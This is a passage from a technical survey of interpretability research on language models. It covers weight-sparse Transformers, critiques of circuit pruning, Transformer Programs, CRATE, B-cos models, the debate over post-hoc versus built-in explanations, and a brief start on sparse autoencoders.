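A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use, mainly because of hardware. Graphics processors have special units that multiply whole blocks of a matrix at once, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered over many blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's H100, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Skipping the zeros on the slower part of the chip saves time only when less than 1% of the weights are nonzero.

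A regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, suits the special units better, but it can at most double the speed. Training also has to compute updates for the zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the waste considerably, but they argue that even purpose-built chips couldn't make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because each weight would need its own route through the chip.

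The researchers don't expect to train leading models this way. In a post about the work, they say their goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. At the current ratio, training it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable dense model. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems as unsolved.

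### Sparse circuits for dense models

Training a small sparse model alongside a dense one could avoid part of this problem if the sparse model explained the dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two with bridges, which translate between their activations before every attention and feed-forward step. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder from sparse to dense. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other for making the same prediction as the dense model. Two four-layer models have eight steps each, so they can be combined in 256 ways, but training covers only the combinations that switch models once.

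A bridge also lets an experimenter transfer a change from the sparse model to the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate this change and add it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. They also edited a channel that indicates whether a line begins with a word such as `while` and so should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose too, but less. The researchers picked both channels by hand, and the results show only that the dense model responds to the same information, not that it processes it through the same connections.

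Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the second model. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ of a finished model by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|hW - hAB\|^2 \quad \text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector from a small sample of text, so the approximation is most accurate for inputs the model receives. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. Standard factoring methods also produce units, but for a 768 × 3,072 matrix each unit would have 3,840 connections.

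This method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods did to reach the same fidelity to the original model. Its circuits also needed fewer connections to reach the same performance on the test tasks. Yan and colleagues applied it to all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, after fine-tuning the nonzero entries to stop errors from building up. They replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, so that result covers only one step of the computation. The units also read and write in the coordinates of the existing residual stream, which don't necessarily align with features in a model trained without a limit on its weights.

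Deleting weights from a finished model doesn't seem to help. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights of an image-classifying Transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual image classes then contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, but slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which contained 15% of all nodes. This suggests that the benefit Gao and colleagues found depends on training under the limit, though their models were also much sparser and processed text instead of images.

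### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

All the measurements of circuit size rely on pruning, which searches a huge number of possible subcircuits for one that performs well. The search could find a part of the model that solves the task in a way the complete model doesn't, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect safeguard. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, requires a circuit to keep working when irrelevant nodes' activations are replaced with their values on other text, and when values that supposedly mean the same thing are swapped. Their circuits don't fully pass this test, and in early experiments even the first requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

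In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication using models trained on simple English stories. It covered three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- choosing "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged …", where the pronoun refers to the first person
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop

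The main result mostly held in the replication. On both pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits are not a direct result of setting weights to zero. The circuits also looked interpretable.

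The replication then tested whether the circuits were faithful. In a nonsense version of the first task, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. A small circuit that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

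Pruning also changed the role of some nodes. In the complete model, one attention head at the last position attended strongly to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's queries and keys, so it attended equally to all words. The circuit worked only because the head's remaining values were close to zero everywhere except at names. Another node responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the circuit. A third node separated questions from statements only after pruning.

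The most worrying result is that a pruned circuit can behave very differently from the complete model on new kinds of input. In the second task, every example used for pruning named one man and one woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. With two people of the same gender, only the first method works. The complete model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it mostly used the first method. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender pairs.

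Layer normalization is part of the cause, because it scales up what remains after most nodes are removed. In the replication, fixing the normalization divisors at their values in the complete model made circuits much larger. It also made a larger model's circuits generalise better and a smaller model's generalise worse. Zhang found that the same effect can bias comparisons between dense and pruned models by making the pruned models' circuits look smaller.

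The replication's author concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results have little bearing on the value of sparse training. The author set deleted nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues do, might have been more faithful. The proposed next step is to find a better measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it and check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. A reply suggests ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the excluded nodes, so that pruning can't rely on deletions whose effects happen to cancel. Until someone makes this comparison, it is unclear how much of the 16-fold reduction would remain. This criticism applies less to the bracket predictions, because they held in the complete model.

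Even an ideal method might not find a unique circuit for a task. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites work arguing that several circuits with different structures can each be faithful for the same task.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test sparse training without circuits, by checking whether individual weights have understandable roles. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) reports that 17–35% of nonzero weights in two sparse models are interpretable, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the method in detail and adds a stricter test.

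They set one feed-forward weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. Gemini 3 Flash then writes about 100 candidate rules for these places, each a short program such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a rule $f$, they switch the weight back on only where the rule applies:

$$\mathrm{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight active only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight active only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, recovery is 90%. If keeping it active only where the rule does not apply reduces the increase to 0.0009, the inverse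 score is 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule applies to at most half of all positions and has a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse score of at most 25%.

The table gives results on text that Gemini hadn't seen. The last column counts only weights that pass reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Interpretable, one sample | Interpretable, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
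| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication's sparse model, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication's dense model, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small public dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Rules for OpenAI's model may be easier to write because Python has many fixed keywords and symbols. A dense model has many more nonzero weights, so each one usually has a smaller effect that is harder to measure. This probably explains part of the gap, but the gap remains among weights with a large effect, of which 20–30% are interpretable in the sparse models and at most 3% in the dense ones. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

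In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds to numbers in general, and its nine input weights have narrower rules, such as one for single digits and another for three-digit numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. This share is not very informative, because widening the model with more zero weights would raise it without explaining anything new.

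The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Most test a single token, and few extend beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. A weight whose role depends on meaning or on distant text therefore counts as uninterpretable, even if a person could describe it. For this reason, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their percentages a lower bound. They haven't tested whether the rules hold on text unlike the training data, or whether larger sparse models would give similar results.

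## Redesigns that constrain every component

Transformer Programs, CRATE and B-cos language models each apply a single rule to the whole model. Transformer Programs allow only steps that software can rewrite as Python code. CRATE derives every layer from one mathematical objective. B-cos language models restrict each layer so that the model's output is a sum of contributions from the input tokens. Setting most weights to zero, by contrast, limits how many connections a model has but leaves the remaining heads and neurons working as they do in an ordinary Transformer.

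### A programming language for Transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) presents RASP, a small programming language for describing what a Transformer can compute. Its variables are lists with one value per position. For the text "hello", `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as a feed-forward layer does, so 3 × `indices` is [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].

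Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, implement an attention head. `select` compares each position's query with every position's key, and writes 1 in a table where the pair meets a condition and 0 elsewhere. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions.

For example, a RASP program can reverse a text of any length with two heads. Suppose "a b c" is at positions 1 to 3, followed by an end marker at position 4. The first head finds the end marker and copies its position number, 4, to every other position. An elementwise step then subtracts each position's own number from 4, so position 1 gets 4 − 1 = 3. The second head copies the token at position 3, "c", to position 1.

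*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working Transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP for decoder-only models. But there is no clear way to turn an arbitrary trained Transformer into a RASP program, so Friedman, Wettig and Chen train a model whose parts already correspond to lines of code (*Learning Transformer Programs*, 2023).

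### From trained weights to Python

In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is a list of named variables. Each variable takes one of $k$ values and is stored as its own $k$ numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. A head appends its output as a new variable instead of adding it to the existing numbers, so two heads can never write to the same place. A model with two layers, one head per layer and $k = 10$ ends up with four variables (the token, its position and one output per head), stored as 40 numbers.

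Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A $k \times k$ table with a single 1 in every row matches each query value to one key value. The head attends to the nearest match, or to the first token if there is none. A second kind of head adds up the values at all matching positions, which lets it count. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables that read two variables and output a third.

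Training can't adjust yes-or-no choices gradually, so it starts with random mixtures of the options and slowly sharpens them. It divides the options' scores by a temperature, which falls from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, and then applies a softmax. After training, software keeps the most probable option for each choice and writes the model out as Python.

A histogram program has to state how often each token occurs in the input. Simplified, the code for its counting head is:

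```python
def matches(query, key):
    return query == key

pattern = select(tokens, tokens, matches)
counts = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
```

The variable `ones` is 1 at every position, so adding it up over the matches counts them. For the input 3 0 3 5, the head computes:

| Token | Matches with 3, 0, 3, 5 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
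| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

A final classifier adds up each variable's contribution to the score of every possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. Its weights remain ordinary real numbers, so this part of the model isn't a list of discrete rules.

### Accuracy on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues trained programs on seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for tasks about matching brackets. On five tasks, more than 99% of output tokens were correct, but a program can get most tokens right without getting the whole answer right. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the tests with a wider range of model sizes and added two addition tasks. They also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table shows the best model for each task.

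| Task | Correct tokens, Friedman and colleagues | Correct tokens, Lee and colleagues | Correct whole answers, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Brackets, one type | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Brackets, two types | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Ranking tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
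| Addition | | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| Addition with position hints | | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Even the histogram program, with its perfect score, had an error. Given seven copies of 4, it output 6 at every position. The Python code showed that it had counted seven correctly but had no answer label for 7, because no training example had a count of seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. The readable code revealed why the original program failed, though an exhaustive test like this doesn't require such code.

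Longer programs are much harder to understand. Friedman and colleagues found that a sorting program of about 300 lines relied on many rules of thumb. One head checks for a 1 when filling early positions and a 4 when filling later ones, then makes that number more likely there. A person would write a sorting program with a head that attends to all smaller tokens, but the one-to-one matching rule makes this hard to express. Models that allowed several matches per query performed about as well and were harder to read.

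The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned heads and feed-forward parts. For the input 1 3 4 3 4 4 4, the right answer is 4 3 1, but one program returned 4 4 1. A head had correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier's weights turned this count into −8.6 points for the answer 3 and only −1.4 for the answer 4, so the program returned a second 4 instead of the 3. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in this way, but they didn't recover the program's overall method.

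### Why training fails on longer inputs

When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum input length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, accuracy fell much further for Transformer Programs than for ordinary Transformers. In the hardest setting, the gap was more than 50 percentage points.

They attribute this mainly to training, because there is often a correct program that training doesn't find. On text reversal, for example, a two-layer model trained from random weights got only 23–24% of tokens right. They then set both heads' variables and matching rules by hand, along with the variables that the feed-forward layer reads. Training filled in the rest, and three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. The heads are the harder part to train. Accuracy was at most 40% when training also had to find the second head's matching rule, but stayed around 95% when it instead had to find which variables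 the feed-forward layer reads.

The final move to discrete choices can also ruin a good solution. Lee and colleagues' addition model got 90.5% of answers right while it still used soft mixtures, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. They also tried several changes from *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Song, 2025), an extension meant to improve training. On frequency ranking, these changes lowered token accuracy from 82% to 65% on average. This was their own implementation on one task, so it doesn't show that the extension fails in general. Changing the training examples worked better and helped raise the share of correct additions from 2.7% to 76.3%.

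The restricted operations may also become impractical for larger problems. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for adding $n$-digit numbers needs $n + 2$ layers. Their frequency-ranking program uses a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for $N$ positions and $V$ symbols, so 8 positions and 6 symbols require about 260,000 entries. They don't claim that these programs are the smallest possible.

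### Transformer Programs for language

For language tasks, Friedman and colleagues represented each word by several learned variables instead of one variable with thousands of values. They compared the programs with ordinary Transformers trained on the same small datasets, and with simple baselines. The baseline for finding names gives each word its most common label. The baseline for the other tasks is based only on which words occur in the text, not their order.

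| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary Transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news (F1, out of 100) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Classifying questions | 74.8% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 92.6% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| News topics | 89.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The programs match or beat the ordinary Transformer on three of the five tasks. But on the last three tasks, the simple baseline comes within about 2 points of the ordinary Transformer, so these tasks hardly test whether a program can use word order. All five are classification tasks, which are much easier than predicting the next token in arbitrary text.

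The program that finds names shows how readable such a model can be. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and one value of that variable makes the label "location" more likely. That value covers prepositions such as "at" and "In", which makes sense before a place name, but it also covers "Saturday" and "match". Even a variable with its own place in the stream can therefore have values that mix several meanings.

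### One objective for every layer

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, start with a description of what good token vectors look like and derive layers that should produce them. They tested the resulting design, CRATE, on images, where each token is a small patch of the picture. The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is

$$\max_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(Z) - R^c(Z;U) - \lambda\|Z\|_0\big]$$

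The matrix $Z = f(X)$ holds the vectors that the model $f$ computes from the input $X$, with one column of $d$ numbers for each of $N$ tokens. $R$ is the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the vectors to a precision of $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^TZ\Big), \qquad R^c(Z;U) = \sum_k R(U_k^TZ)$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and logarithms to base 2, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) take 3.3 bits to encode, while two copies of (3, 0) take 2.1. Each $U_k$ is a learned set of $p$ directions that define a subspace, and $R^c$ adds up the bits needed after projecting the vectors onto each subspace (with $p$ in place of $d$ in the formula). The last term counts the nonzero numbers in $Z$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this count. The objective therefore favours vectors that are varied overall, are compact within each subspace and have mostly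 zero entries.

A CRATE layer improves this objective in two steps. The first step should lower $R^c$ by moving $Z$ against its gradient:

$$\nabla R^c = \gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^TZ\,\big(I + \gamma(U_k^TZ)^T(U_k^TZ)\big)^{-1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p}{N\epsilon^2}$$

Yu and colleagues approximate the inverse matrix and apply a softmax to the products between tokens. Apart from a constant factor, the step becomes

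$$Y = Z + \sum_k U_k\,(U_k^TZ)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^TZ)^T(U_k^TZ)\big)$$

This is self-attention with $U_k^T$ as the query, key and value matrix of head $k$, and $U_k$ as its output matrix.

The second step replaces the feed-forward layer and makes the vectors sparse, using a learned matrix $D$ called a dictionary:

$$Z_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Y + \eta D^T(Y - DY) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

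Here $\eta$ is the step size. If $D$ is the identity matrix and $\eta\lambda$ is 0.1, the vector (0.9, 0.05, −0.3) becomes (0.8, 0, 0). To derive this step, Yu and colleagues replace the count of nonzero numbers with the sum of their absolute values. They also assume the columns of $D$ are nearly perpendicular, so the step barely changes $R(Z)$. Each layer takes one step of a method that normally needs many.

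### Whether CRATE's layers do what they should

Yu and colleagues measured $R^c$ and the share of nonzero numbers at each layer of trained models. Both mostly fell from layer to layer, and they fell more in trained models than in untrained ones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats this claim.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a flaw in the derivation of the attention step. We can see it with one token, one direction and $\gamma = 1$, where $R^c = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+z^2)$. The exact gradient is $z/(1+z^2)$. The usual approximation gives $z - z^3$, but the attention step keeps only the $-z^3$. Starting from $z = 0.5$ with a step size of 1, and before adding the softmax, the three versions give:

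| Gradient used | New value of $z$ | Effect on $R^c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | Falls |
| Both approximate terms | 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 | Falls |
| Only the second term | 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 | Rises |

Hu and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 12 attention steps and random weights. Every step raised the quantity it was meant to lower. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) describes a version that also shrinks the old vector, so the criticism may not apply to every implementation.

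CRATE as Yu and colleagues used it also departs from the derivation by learning the output matrix freely instead of using $U_k$. Hu and colleagues compared this version with others on two sets of small images:

| Attention step | Accuracy, 10 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| As derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that it lowers $R^c$ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed, without justification from theory | 85.5% | 60.6% |
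| Output matrix learned freely (CRATE) | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign helps, but the two versions with the best accuracy don't follow from the objective. In complete models with random weights, the combined objective still improved over the first nine layers, perhaps because the sparse-coding step also compresses the vectors. Training then made the objective worse at nearly every layer. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding, but they measured two terms separately, on different images. Hu and colleagues suggest that too much compression discards information the task needs.

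The objective may still be useful. Among 64 trained models, those with better values of it tended to have a smaller gap between training loss and loss on new data. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.1 points.

Even a perfect derivation would explain only the purpose of each layer. Training sets the subspaces $U_k$ and the dictionary $D$, and the objective does not indicate whether a given subspace represents fur, wheels or verbs. Yu and colleagues call CRATE "fully mathematically interpretable", but in a longer 2023 version of their paper they still use post-hoc methods to find out what its vectors represent.

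### CRATE compared with standard models

The Vision Transformer (ViT) is the standard design for images. The table compares it with CRATE after training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The last column gives accuracy on a set of small images in 100 classes after fine-tuning.

| Model | Weights | ImageNet | Small images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 million | 71.5% | 81.8% |
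| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 million | 66.7% | 78.9% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 million | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% | 83.6% |

Yu and colleagues describe CRATE's performance as close to ViT's, which is fair for models with about 22 million weights, but CRATE-Large scores slightly below ViT-Tiny on ImageNet despite having more than 13 times as many weights. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (2024) made three changes to the design and reached 83.9% with a larger model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. According to *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), a later version's attention needs time and memory proportional to the input length.

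Bai and Ma adapted CRATE to predict text and compared it with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. Their largest CRATE has 12 layers and 81 million weights, fewer than GPT-2's 124 million because each head uses a single matrix for its queries, keys and values. Both trained on 160 billion tokens. CRATE predicts text worse than GPT-2. Bai and Ma attribute this partly to the forced sparsity, but having fewer weights could also contribute.

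To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from the description. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The columns differ in the passages used for the test.

| Layers | Strongest and random passages, CRATE and GPT-2 | Random passages only | Short passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9, 8.8 | 4.8, 8.9 | 10.1, 14.2 |
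| 2 | 8.1, 4.2 | 7.0, 2.0 | 11.4, 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1, 3.6 | 8.4, 1.4 | 11.2, 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0, 5.4 | 6.4, 3.1 | 10.4, 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8, 6.3 | 5.1, 2.7 | 8.9, 8.7 |

The improvement of up to 103% reported in the abstract is for random passages with six layers. With 12 layers, CRATE's lead is only 7% on the first measure and 3% on the last, and with one layer GPT-2 scores higher on all three. Random passages mainly test whether a neuron stays inactive on irrelevant text. CRATE's neurons use a ReLU with a threshold, which sets many activations to exactly zero, whereas GPT-2 uses a smooth function. Comparing CRATE with an ordinary Transformer that has the same kind of threshold would show how much of the gain comes from CRATE's derivation. Sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 models with up to three layers also score higher than CRATE on short passages.

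### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, redesign a language model to show how much each input token contributed to an answer. They use a transform that Böhle and colleagues introduced for image models in 2022. An ordinary weighted sum $w \cdot x$ equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The B-cos transform raises the cosine to a power $B$, as in the formula given by Gao and colleagues in their survey:

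$$\mathrm{B\text{-}cos}(x; w) = \|\hat{w}\|\,\|x\|\,|c|^B\,\mathrm{sgn}(c), \qquad c = \cos(x, \hat{w})$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and sgn restores the sign of the cosine. Take $B = 2$ and the input (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input and give 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would give 3. A unit can produce a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training tends to align the weights with patterns that matter for the task.

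Since $\|x\|\,c = \hat{w} \cdot x$, we can rewrite the transform as

$$\mathrm{B\text{-}cos}(x; w) = |c|^{B-1}\,(\hat{w} \cdot x)$$

For a given text, $|c|^{B-1}$ is just a number, so a layer of such units multiplies its input by a matrix. Attention is also a weighted sum once its weights are known. If every step has this form, multiplying the matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$ of all $L$ layers gives a single matrix for the whole model:

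$$y = W_L(x)\cdots W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x = \sum_j W_j(x)\,x_j$$

Each term is the contribution of one token $x_j$ to the output. The terms account for the whole output only if the model has no added constants, such as the vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ in an ordinary feed-forward layer, because a constant doesn't belong to any token.

Wang and colleagues convert a pretrained language model to the B-cos form and fine-tune it on a task instead of training a model from scratch. This is more efficient than earlier B-cos methods. The explanations describe the converted model, which may reach its answers differently from the original. Gao and colleagues warn that designs of this type tend to reduce what a model can express and how efficiently it trains.

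A ReLU network without added constants also produces an exact sum of contributions. Each ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, so the network acts as a single matrix on any given input. B-cos models add the pressure towards alignment, which should make the contributions more meaningful.

The contributions also don't show what would happen if a word were missing, because the matrix depends on the whole text. Suppose a text has two tokens, represented by the numbers 3 and 4, and the model has a single unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and $B = 2$.

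| Text | Cosine | Contribution of token 1 | Contribution of token 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |

Removing the second token lowers the output by 3.92, although its listed contribution was 3.2. The divisor in layer normalization causes the same problem for direct logit attribution. Researchers therefore still have to test an exact list of contributions by removing tokens and measuring the change in the output.

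### Explaining the same mistake

The three designs would help in different ways if a model classified the review "not bad" as negative. A B-cos model would show how much "not" and "bad" each contributed, but not which steps combined them. With a Transformer Program, a researcher could check whether any head at "bad" reads the previous word, and correct the rule or the training examples if none does. CRATE's objective describes every layer the same way whether the answer is right or wrong, so a researcher would still have to analyze the trained weights to find the cause.

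## Redesigning the Transformer or analysing a standard one

To find out why a language model misread "not bad", researchers can train a model designed to reveal part of the reason, or they can analyse a standard Transformer with separate tools. Redesigned models usually predict somewhat less accurately or need more computation. Separate tools leave the model unchanged, but many of them explain it through a second model that only approximates it. Researchers disagree about which drawback is worse, partly because they have few reliable ways to tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one.

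### The case for building the explanation in

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to using opaque models in criminal justice and healthcare and explaining them afterwards. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, she argues, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones.

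An accurate imitation of a model can still give the wrong reason for the model's predictions. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again rely on age and criminal history, not explicitly on race. Both are correlated with race, so an imitation could use race to reproduce their predictions and wrongly present it as the reason. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use.

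She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. A model with three rules about age and past crimes was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped more, because they let the team correct errors in the data.

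These examples involve structured data, with a column for each meaningful quantity, and Rudin makes her claim mainly for such data. Text has no such columns, so her evidence on accuracy has little bearing on language models, though her point about imitations still applies to them.

Guide Labs makes a related argument about language models. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing pushes the activations to divide into meaningful units. Post-hoc methods then search for a structure that training had no reason to create. For example, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The company therefore requires an explanation to meet five conditions:

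- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered changes of this kind.
- **Interpretation:** the human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

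For a token's logit, agreement means

$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the measured change, $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the predicted change and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. If an explanation implies that removing a concept will lower a logit by 3.2, and the logit falls by 3.0, the error is 0.2.

Guide Labs accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed but objects that nothing guarantees they will. Architecture alone doesn't guarantee all five conditions either. A concept module provides nativeness, but its names may be incomplete, as leakage shows, and its coverage varies. Researchers therefore have to measure the completeness of the names and the coverage in a redesigned model too.

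The company also points out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so correct explanations of them may contradict each other. It therefore gives every training run the same list of concepts to use in explanations, but the layers that activate those concepts can still differ from run to run.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Post-hoc tools can explain models that people already use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the circuit-tracing method for popular models with public weights. Only the developer of a closed model has the access these tools need.

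Analysing a standard Transformer doesn't change its predictions, so the model loses no capability, but the analysis takes computation and effort. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its tool requires significant resources up front, after which the tool can be used on any number of prompts.

Gao and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods are more faithful when they change a model's internal parts and measure the effect. They still object that the results are so detailed that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the model's overall behaviour.

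### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by giving each feature its own number. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$z = f_{\mathrm{enc}}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = f_{\mathrm{dec}}(z), \qquad L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

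The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second term adds up the entries of $z$, which are never negative, and so favours using few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose $h$ is (2.1, 2.0), $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the decoder has learned three feature vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71).

| Features used | Entries of $z$ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
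|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2.1 and 2.0 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
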